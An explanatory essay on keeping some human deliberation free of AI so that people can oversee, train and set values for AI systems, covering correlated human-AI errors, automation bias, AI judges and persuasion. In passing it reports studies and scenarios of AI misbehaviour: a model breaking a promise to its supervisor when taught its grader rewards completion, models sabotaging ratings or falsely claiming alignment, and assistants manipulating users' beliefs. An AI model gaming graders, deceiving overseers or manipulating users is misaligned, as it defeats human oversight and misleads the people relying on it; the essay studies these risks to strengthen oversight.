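# Keeping Some Human Deliberation Free of AI, as a Check on Future AI Systems

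## What does it mean to keep human deliberation free of AI?

Human-only deliberation means people reasoning together towards a judgment without AI taking part or supplying text, facts or arguments. Almost all deliberation was like this before chatbots came into wide use, whether in juries, committees or online arguments. The question now is whether people should keep some of it that way on purpose, in enclaves, which are groups, places or bodies of text that exclude AI by rule and have some way to check that people follow the rule.

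The question matters because people check what AI systems do, and AI companies train their models on what people write and prefer. If AI has already shaped those people's judgment, a reviewer may overlook the same mistakes the AI makes, and a company may train a new model on habits people picked up from older models, while treating them as human opinion. How likely this is, and how much it would matter, depends on what oversight, training and deliberation involve, and on what "free of AI" could mean for a person living in 2026.

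### How people oversee AI

Oversight here covers people checking, rating, correcting or deciding on what AI systems do. The working definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) centres on people monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. In the paper's hospital example, a program analyses head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the flags and decides on treatment. Other people oversee this arrangement. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a slow change in how well the program performs.

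People oversee AI systems on different timescales. A radiologist may correct one patient's report in real time, while a developer may study months of results and then retrain the whole system. A compliance officer can also order retraining after reading patients' reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar range: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. As people move from in the loop to over it, they see fewer individual cases, and more of their contribution is judging what good performance would be.

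The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a legal requirement does not ensure that people oversee them well. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers miss errors, add their own biases, or bear responsibility for harms they cannot prevent. One well-known failure is automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's answer that they would have rejected if they had checked it themselves.

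### How models learn from people

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the collection for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, contains more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The sources include web crawls, licensed datasets, physical texts, and chats from users who gave permission.

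Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, and for this people provide judgements as well as text. Typically, a worker sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices, called preference data, to train models towards what people approve of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model mentions workers from data platforms who do this "preference selection", along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

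Both documents also list synthetic data, which other models generated, so the company has already chosen to use data that is only partly human. Too much synthetic data risks model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy. Text and ratings can also lose their human origin independently of each other. For example, a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice supplies a rating that looks exactly like one based on the worker's own judgment.

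### What deliberation adds to an opinion

An ordinary poll records what people think when the pollster calls, often about something they have barely considered. The political scientist James Fishkin developed an alternative, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes its steps. A representative random sample of citizens answers questions about policy proposals. They then read vetted, balanced material, discuss the issues in small structured groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward they answer the same questions again, and this second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, and participants tend to know more by the end.

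Deliberation often shifts average opinion considerably, but not always. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the outset, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. Discussion doesn't reliably bring people together either. *Beyond Polarization*, an analysis of three large deliberative polls (2026), found that the spread of opinion narrowed on some questions and widened on others. If deliberation is worth protecting, it can't simply be because it changes minds or produces agreement. A better reason may be that participants have faced the case against their own view, and that the record shows which reasons withstood challenge.

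In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of 498 respondents to the Shin-Kori poll and had them debate in groups of six. Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across six models. After the debates, every model had a majority for halting construction, whereas the human panel had favored resuming it. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier turns, and final support was within nine percentage points of the level after the debates. The simulated sessions had no moderators or experts to question, so the comparison with the human panel is a little unfair to the agents. In the team's other debates, the agents answered one another respectfully and often switched sides. But most of that switching would also have happened without any discussion, so a transcript that reads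 like deliberation is weak evidence that any took place.

### Five grades of AI influence

AI influence means any effect of AI output on what a person writes or thinks, from pasted text to views absorbed over years. That range is too wide for a rule, but an example can help divide it up. Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI model answer patients' questions at night with no nurse reading the answers. Ana, a patient, posts two paragraphs against the plan on a public forum. Her post could have come about in any of five ways.

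*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voluntary disclosure scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI). The table includes the nearest level on this scale for comparison.

| Grade of influence | How Ana's post came about | Nearest REAL level |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | She asked a chatbot for a post against the plan and pasted the result. | 5 |
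| AI edited it | She wrote a draft and had a chatbot tighten it. | 1 for spelling and grammar, 3 for light rewording, 4 if the meaning changes |
| AI supplied its facts or arguments | She asked a chatbot what could go wrong, closed the window and wrote the post herself. | 2 |
| She had earlier discussed the subject with AI | A month ago she spent an evening talking over AI in medicine with a chatbot. She wrote the post unaided. | 0, unless she counts that evening as brainstorming |
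| She has only lived among AI-written text | She has never used a chatbot, but AI wrote some of the articles, leaflets and posts she reads. | 0 |

The grades run roughly from the most visible AI influence to the least visible, rather than from worst to mildest. On the REAL scale, AI-supplied ideas rank below a light AI edit, and Goumiri and colleagues treat a higher level as a higher risk of bias, fabricated facts and lost human agency. That order makes sense for a reader who wants to know how much of a text is machine-made, but it is the wrong way round for a hospital that wants Ana's post as a check on the night-time model. A light edit leaves her objection intact, while an objection that came from a chatbot is still the chatbot's after she puts it in her own words.

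*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) cites studies of writing aids in which relying on a model's suggestions moved writers from generating ideas towards evaluating the options on offer. If Ana picks the best of five objections on a chatbot's list, she has exercised some judgment, but a sixth objection that the list left out may never reach the forum.

Other scales also cover only how the text was produced. One part of *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) has six levels, five of which distinguish ways for AI to produce words, from completing a phrase to running a multi-step pipeline. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts texts into human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. Neither scheme accounts for AI's influence on the writer through a conversation last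 month or years of reading, and it is hard to see how a label on a document could.

So "free of AI" has a clear meaning only when we state which grades of AI influence it excludes. Human-only deliberation, as defined at the start, excludes AI writing, AI editing and AI-supplied facts or arguments, but allows participants who talked to a chatbot last month. An enclave could also choose its members by their past use of AI, though it would mostly have to rely on what they reported. It could reduce the influence of AI text in its surroundings but hardly remove it.

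### Presence, authorship and independence

People who call a post "really human" may mean that a real person posted it, that the words are that person's own, or that the judgment is independent. Independent here means that the judgment's errors are unrelated to the errors of the AI being judged. These claims are easy to confuse, and people regularly treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

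Verifying that a participant is human does not show that they wrote their own contributions. The forum may have established beyond doubt that Ana is one real person, perhaps through a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a unique person without revealing who. She can still paste in a chatbot's paragraphs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Keeping it Human* describes an event where speakers presented two verification schemes with a similar limit. The head of a platform called Spread explained its anonymous biometric check that readers are human. A speaker from Proofmode, which helped design the trust model of the video platform Divine, described verifying that footage comes from a real device running trusted software. Neither check shows whether the person in a video thought up what they say.

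Writing something without AI does not guarantee that its ideas are independent of AI either. Suppose Ana asks the hospital's own model what might go wrong with the night-time service. It lists slow replies and privacy, but omits that it often gives wrong doses for children. Ana then writes her post without help, but the post leaves out the dosing errors because the model's list did.

A person can hold the formal power to decide and still fail to judge independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without, and left every decision to them. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on it.

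In the reverse case, Ana's neighbour, a retired nurse who writes little English, forms her view of the plan from thirty years on hospital wards and has an AI program translate it. A rule that tests authorship would reject her post, even though her judgment may be the most independent in the thread. If the translation is faithful, a forum that deletes the post because AI wrote the sentences loses the kind of judgment it was looking for.

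Independence is also always relative to a particular AI. Doctors who have never used a chatbot can still share its mistake if they and the chatbot learned from the same outdated textbook. Keeping AI out of deliberation removes only one of the ways human and AI errors become linked.

### Three uses for protected deliberation

An enclave might check AI systems. Its members would examine an AI's answers or decisions and point out mistakes. For this purpose, they need to judge independently of that AI, but using AI to correct the spelling in their reports would do no harm.

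Supplying training data makes different demands. Authorship matters a great deal when a company is collecting text, because even light AI editing puts a model's phrasing into the corpus. Ratings may contain no words at all, so it matters only that the verdict was the rater's own. Training a model on an enclave's discussions can also interfere with checking, because the model has then learned from the people who are supposed to judge it and may have picked up their blind spots.

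The third use is to settle questions of value, such as what AI should be for, which risks are worth running, and who should bear them. These questions have no agreed answers to check against, so nobody can count a group's errors. What matters instead is whether the participants would recognise the reasons that moved them as their own. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that people or institutions must keep the authority to establish and revise the purposes and standards that govern AI, while machines can take over execution, routine decisions and even verification. Someone who accepts this could want a protected process for questions of value and see no need for a protected group of checkers. The three uses need separate arguments, since a person may reasonably accept one and reject the others.

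No established institution runs a reserve of human deliberation for any of these purposes.

### Earlier sanctuaries and human-made labels

The phrase "AI-free sanctuaries" goes back at least to May 2023, when an essay in The Conversation proposed a right to them in four provisional articles. People could opt out of AI support in sensitive areas for as long as they chose. Opting out would bring no economic or social disadvantage. Everyone would have a right to a final determination by a human. Public authorities, together with civil society and companies, would name the areas, such as education and health, and the groups, such as children, that need shelter from intrusive AI. The essay advocated stronger regulation rather than a ban, to preserve people's capacity to think and judge for themselves. The article on human determination comes closest to oversight, but it protects the person whose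 case is being decided and sets no condition on what has influenced the person deciding.

Writers' organisations have since taken a more practical approach, labelling books as human-written. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets authors in the United States certify that a human wrote the text of a book. It began in January 2025 for the Guild's members and later opened to other authors and to publishers, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November 2026. Its almost 3,000 members may use AI for research and outlining and still carry the label, according to *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. A book with an honest label can therefore contain facts that came from a chatbot.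 In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), one of the people behind the Canadian scheme, writing as The Book (and Bird) Room, describes his own label, from the equivalent British programme, as a signed legal declaration and a promise to readers. He has no interest in offering proof.

Newsrooms and universities have their own versions. In September 2026, the trade publication Press Gazette launched a tool called Made by Humans to keep publishers from running misleading AI-generated material (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Oakland University's *Creating AI-Free Learning Spaces* (2026) focuses on what students lose when a campus adopts AI uncritically. A seminar that kept AI out of its reading, arguments and essays would be human-only deliberation in the full sense, though its purpose would be to educate its participants.

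## Why would people who oversee AI need judgment that AI has not shaped?

When a person checks an AI system's answers, the dangerous errors are the ones neither catches. The number of these errors depends on how often the person and the AI are each wrong, and how often they are wrong on the same questions. AI influence can increase that overlap even if the person's overall accuracy stays the same.

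### How shared errors get past a check

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and a person judges each answer. The AI is wrong with probability *a* and the judge with probability *h*. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is zero if the judge is no more likely to slip on the questions the AI gets wrong, and it grows as their errors fall on the same questions. The probability that both are wrong is

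*ah* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from whatever links the two. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula for pairs of AI checkers. They also show that both checkers can be wrong together at most as often as the more accurate one is wrong.

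If *a* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12, so 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong and uncaught at *r* = 0, and 80 are at *r* = 0.5. The AI makes 100 mistakes in both cases, so the judge catches 80 of them in the first case and 20 in the second, while being right about 80% of all the answers in both. Scoring the judge on accuracy alone would miss this difference. The table adds two more judges of the same AI.

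| Judge | *h* | *r* | AI mistakes missed, per 1,000 answers | Good answers rejected, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Equally accurate, linked to the AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| More accurate, linked to the AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 450 |

The linked judge is more accurate but misses nearly three times as many of the AI's mistakes as the independent one. But the independent judge also rejects four times as many good answers, so which judge is better depends on how much harm false alarms do. Independence only helps if the judge has some skill at the task, so the coin-tosser is not much use despite being perfectly independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) accordingly lists better-than-chance human judgment among its formal assumptions.

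Human and AI errors are correlated (*r* > 0) even when the humans judge without AI help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items of the kind that overseers face, such as possibly deceptive answers and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority vote of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The vote and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some questions are hard for everyone, so the practical question is how much AI influence adds to this overlap.

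### What happens when the judge sees the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of people judging answers outside their expertise. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own they were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and their accuracy rose to 71%. They would have done better by copying the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options. This didn't raise their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis this group did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

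The second study gave people a better chance. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 (right 75% of the time), and then researched online without AI for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The two groups' final accuracy was 73% and 74%, a difference that chance could explain.

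Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not its conclusion was right. These participants put in the work, so their overconfidence doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias as laziness, in which a tired reviewer clicks "approve".

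Another ten people did the same task with no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to draw conclusions from, but if the pattern held up, it would mean that showing everyone the AI's answer lowers the best judges' scores towards the AI's level as well as raising the worst judges' scores.

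Shi and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One kind of assistance showed raters three candidate answers with short reasons. The other split the task into steps and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. Accuracy rose on the questions the model got right, but on those it got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the pre-filled steps. This resembles the change from the table's first row to its second, though it is less extreme. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop.

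### When weak approvals become training signals

A careless approval lets one error through. The approval can do more damage if a developer then treats it as evidence that the AI did well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this problem could reinforce itself with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and pause occasionally for their user's approval.

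A feedback loop begins when an agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can read them. After many requests for approval, the user tires and starts to judge by surface signs, such as whether the explanation reads fluently. The developer then uses the approvals to evaluate or retrain the agent. Retraining favours whatever won approval, which may be confident summaries, fewer interruptions, and plans simplified for skimming. The next user then has less to examine and approves even faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer wants well-scrutinised work but measures approval.

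Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their position paper includes no experiment that tests the whole loop, though it cites measurements of some of its links. People take fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They prefer and trust models that flatter them. In real conversations with Claude, some users gave good ratings to exchanges that had distorted their beliefs or values. Much of the evidence that approving agents' actions tires people is self-reported. The least supported link is the one from people's approvals back to the agent, since none of this evidence shows a developer retraining an agent on tired people's approvals and getting one that is harder to oversee.

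Developers could weaken the loop without setting up an enclave. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice, giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and limiting what an agent may do without approval. But they argue that preference data can support oversight only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. A modest number of judgments made without AI might supply that measure, even if ordinary users still gave nearly all the approvals.

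They also describe a slower problem, which is that overseers can lose skills they stop practicing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. Hiding the AI's answer from a reviewer for an hour doesn't restore skills that have faded over two years, so Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Overseers could still use chatbots in the rest of their lives, and none of the experiments above suggests that they need to avoid them. Those experiments measured the effect of having the AI's answer or help while judging, and participants were not screened for earlier AI use.

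### Judging first, and what it costs

If the trouble starts when the judge reads the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to have the judge decide first. The usual mathematical case for combining human and machine judgments assumes something like this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, knowing the human's verdict doesn't help predict the AI's, as in an idealised setting where neither has access to the other's output. Deciding first keeps the AI's answer from influencing the judge, but the two may still make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as having learned from the same misleading textbook.

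Mitchell and colleagues recommend pre-commitment, in which the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation. The reviewer may still change their mind, sometimes rightly, but the first verdict stays on file so that an auditor can later check whether the changes were mostly improvements.

A judge may also be able to guess the model's answer without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human aims. The evaluator knows in advance what the model will claim, and may lean towards believing it because the model is often right about other things.

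*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) compares ways for people to evaluate AI-written responses. When people correct a program's proposed verdicts under time pressure, they tend to believe the program. Experts who score long responses entirely by themselves avoid this influence, but the work is demanding, and they tire, miss details, and let their standards drift. Their scores can contain many errors, so judging alone may lower *r* and raise *h* in the formula above.

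Dietz proposes that people decide what a good response must contain and an AI model looks for it. In the worked example, an expert reads responses about the avocado trade, highlights a passage on criminal groups in Mexico, and writes a note saying why it matters. The model rewrites the note as a question, which the expert can edit, and then searches every response for an answer. The model is not allowed to propose what is relevant. The expert's judgment therefore comes first, and the model does the tedious matching, though Dietz presents a prototype and reports no trial of whether it works better. Because the expert gets ideas from reading AI-written responses, the expert may also miss a point that all of them omit. Dietz advises shuffling the responses and hiding which system wrote each one, but that only guards against favouritism.

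Judging each case before consulting the AI also takes time, including on the many cases that the AI would have got right. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like systems less when they are designed to curb over-reliance. An organisation that adopts the practice will probably have to insist on it.

### Could AI judges do the checking instead?

AI judges are fast and cheap, and often more accurate than the people they would replace. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that compared human and AI ratings of whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them, while the majority vote of human raters recruited online was right on 80.6%. If an overseer wants a second opinion with different errors, a model from another company might seem to offer one at a fraction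 of the price.

But models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the overlap grows with capability. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of human raters and those of a model.

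Mixing model families does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge fixed claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Pairing different families had little effect because roughly half of the joint error came from the formula's first term, which depends on how accurate the two models are, not on how alike they are. Gorbett and colleagues also cite evidence that AI judges favour their own output, which could bias them when they compare an AI's work with a person's. They also cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information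 as two independent votes.

They also show how far models can get by checking one another without an answer key. Suppose two models judge a pair of opposite claims, one that 61 is less than 72 and the other that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts match just as they would if both were right, and comparing more verdicts won't reveal the mistake. Catching it requires a person or tool that can determine the answer independently. A calculator is enough to compare 61 and 72, but recognizing a misleading summary of a patient's history will often take a person.

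A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of them further on invented documents. Some documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while others reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

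This shows that good marks from the grader used to train a model are weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. It doesn't show that human graders are safer, since a model can also learn to please people, as in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A check is more useful if it comes from a judge whose verdicts were never used in the training. People working without AI can be that judge, and so could a separate AI, until a developer starts training on their verdicts.

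Jain and colleagues add a reason that would hold even if AI judges became better than people at everything: a capable model might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest software. They don't conclude that people should check everything. In one of their arrangements, the AI rated the sentences it was confident about, and unaided people rated the other 280. The people were right on 71.3% of those 280, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combination reached 89.3% overall, and 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. Shi and colleagues tried 260 similar set-ups on safety tasks and found no average gain over using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people see only the answers the AI is unsure about, they also miss its confident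 mistakes, which may be the ones that most need a second look.

### When assisted judges catch more

People often can't judge well without help, although the discussion so far has assumed they can. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study began by answering 55% of two-choice questions correctly, so keeping people like them away from AI would protect judgment that is barely better than chance. As AI systems take on harder work, more of it will be impossible for an unaided person to assess, and an overseer who refuses help may end up with no useful opinion.

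The best evidence for AI assistance comes from a study of court review. Each year the Los Angeles Superior Court reviews as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases, which creditors can win because the defendant never responded. Staff spend about four minutes on each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. They then trained 66 law students and randomly gave half an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on.

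The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They overruled most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. When the creditor had asked for more than the complaint allowed, unaided students caught 61% of the cases and assisted students caught 94%, on a small sample of 18. An independent reviewer who misses this discrepancy does not protect a defendant who is about to lose part of their wages. Similarly, *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

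Assistance made people worse at catching the model's errors in Shi and colleagues' tasks. It probably worked here because the students could open the cited page and check the date or the sum themselves. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. Someone judging whether a chatbot is being deceptive has no comparable source to check.

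Jain and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They gave different groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on the sentences it was unsure about. Seeing search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the verdict with the AI's reasoning or its confidence, they followed it even when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, unaided accuracy across the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were unaided.

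These trials give good reason not to show people AI verdicts, but much weaker reason not to let them use AI to find things. An enclave that followed the strict definition of human-only deliberation would have to give up both, so its members could not even use an AI tool to locate the right page of a 55-page file. That is a real loss on some tasks, but it protects against a subtler influence, since a tool that chooses which evidence people see can leave something out.

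### Facts and acceptability

The objection about skill is strongest when a question has a right answer that is hard to find. For example, the hospital that plans to let an AI model answer patients at night needs to know whether the model gives wrong doses for children, which is a technical question. A pharmacist with the logs and a good search tool will answer it better than a group of unaided patients, and it would be unreasonable to keep the pharmacist from using the tool unless it shares the model's mistakes.

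Whether to accept one wrong dose in ten thousand in exchange for quick answers at three in the morning is a question of value, so *a*, *h* and *r* have no meaning here, and nobody can show that an assisted judge scores higher. Jain and colleagues say that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That seems a little strong, because people misjudge what they would accept if they knew more. But people's lack of technical skill no longer disqualifies them from judging questions of value.

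Most oversight mixes the two, and the division of labour that Dietz proposes for scoring text would apply here too. A patients' group could decide without AI that it most wants to prevent dosing errors in children, and how many errors would be too many. The pharmacist could then count them using every tool available, including AI.

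## Why might people want to settle their values without AI taking part?

When a patients' group decides how many dosing errors are too many, its members can't check their decision against a correct answer to find out whether a chatbot misled them. A pharmacist can correct a wrong figure from the chatbot, but if the chatbot gradually changes how much the members mind the errors, they may be quite satisfied with their decision because they now judge it by the changed standard. The arguments for settling values without AI are therefore mostly about how people arrive at a view and whether they would endorse the influences that led them there.

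### Competition and what people come to want

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" broadly, to cover thinking about what we want, learning about the world and working out disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition rewards people for adopting whichever ideas spread best and for handing work to whichever AI is available first, even if they would reject both on reflection. Christiano fears that as AI speeds up competition, the pressure to win will shape people's values before they have had time to think about them.

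One remedy would be for two rivals, Alice and Bob, to pause their competition until they have worked out what they want. They would have to stop fighting and also halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. The pause would shift the balance of power, for instance by making military strength worth less, so whoever stood to lose would resist it.

Christiano's alternative is to let the competition continue but keep it from affecting the deliberation. Without AI, this works only in part. Alice and Bob can compete now and reflect later, but years of competing will have changed them both. If they had AI systems that reliably did what they intended, they could hand the competing over. The systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep Alice and Bob safe while they deliberated at their own pace. Once the two knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems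 how to use the influence gained. Misaligned AI would make things worse, since the best way to compete might be to empower systems with aims of their own, and society would drift towards whatever goals the most capable systems pursue.

Christiano's argument supports excluding AI from deliberation only where the AI would bring competition into it, so the case for an AI-free enclave is weaker than it first appears. In his example, Alice and Bob need a place to think that is protected from competition, but AI provides that protection, and Christiano would let them delegate to an AI once they trust its judgment more than their own.

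Persuasion could set Alice and Bob competing again. They need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't and hearing good arguments is part of weighing a view. But in the same conversation, Alice could leave out inconvenient facts or play on Bob's fears. Each therefore has a reason to become the better persuader, possibly with the help of an AI that neither fully trusts. Christiano suggests that they could agree not to manipulate each other, or deliberate apart for a long time and then reconvene. Either might come back with hostile intentions, though, and he doubts that complete separation is possible.

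### Does good deliberation depend on competition?

Christiano admits that competition also limits bad reasoning. A community that reasons terribly normally falls behind others, but if deliberation were perfectly separated from competition, that community would keep its resources and could spend them on something nobody really likes.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks the problem may be much more fundamental. In reply to Christiano, Dai asked whether deliberation had got as far as it has only because of competition. In Dai's account, the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to match European living standards. Dai also argues that people hold beliefs, like they wear clothes, partly to signal something about themselves, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions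 do. In the past, some groups happened on unusually effective standards, and competition spread them. If AI systems take over the competing, standards would keep drifting, but competition would no longer select the more effective ones.

Christiano saw little evidence of permanent backsliding, and thought that violence and insecure property often played an essential part in major backsliding. Dai conceded that direct evidence was hard to find, since nobody can observe the far future, but pointed to what looked like severe backsliding in American public debate at the time.

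They also exchanged guesses about how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about the rest. Dai thought the total was easily above 50%. Neither derived these figures from anything, so they are useful mainly for showing where the two disagree. Dai expects many people to talk themselves into bad ideas and never recover. Christiano worries most that people will gain the power to make a mistaken view permanent, and is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible.

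If Dai is right, an enclave could go wrong just because it is cut off. A permanent group that hears only its own members might drift, though a three-day panel hardly has time to. Several enclaves working separately would be safer than one, since each could learn what the others had concluded. They would still need some contact with people outside, which would bring in AI influence.

### Persuasion and the retreat into bubbles

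In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes considers how AI might become persuasive enough to affect a whole society's thinking. Barnes doubts that a short conversation will often have much influence, because political canvassing has small effects and evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Friends and partners probably have far more influence because they spend far more time with a person, and an AI companion or assistant could spend that much time with everyone.

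Barnes imagines an AI assistant that at first gives correct answers about everyday matters its users can check. They come to trust it on matters they can't check, and eventually let it choose and summarise their news. If its developer trains it on users' approval, it may learn to give compelling arguments for what they already think and weak ones for the other side. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and 15% for an AI so persuasive that people would have a 50% chance of trusting it above other sources even after being warned it might lie. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up" and puts the whole danger at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

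In the pessimistic scenario, fear of manipulation causes much of the harm. Parents worry that someone else's AI will capture their children, so they admit only content that fits their own ideology. Other groups do the same, and eventually the groups can no longer reason with one another. An enclave that keeps AI out for fear of manipulation could also lose the ability to reason with other groups if its members came to treat every unwelcome argument as an attack.

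Christiano and Dai argued about whether people would need to retreat like this. Dai saw only two long-run defences. People could solve metaphilosophy, which means working out what makes a philosophical argument correct and building AI that can tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones. Or they could withdraw into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs and block everything else. Christiano expected defences closer to computer security. Automated systems would read each message first and warn of its likely effect, and senders who did harm would face legal liability or lose a deposit.

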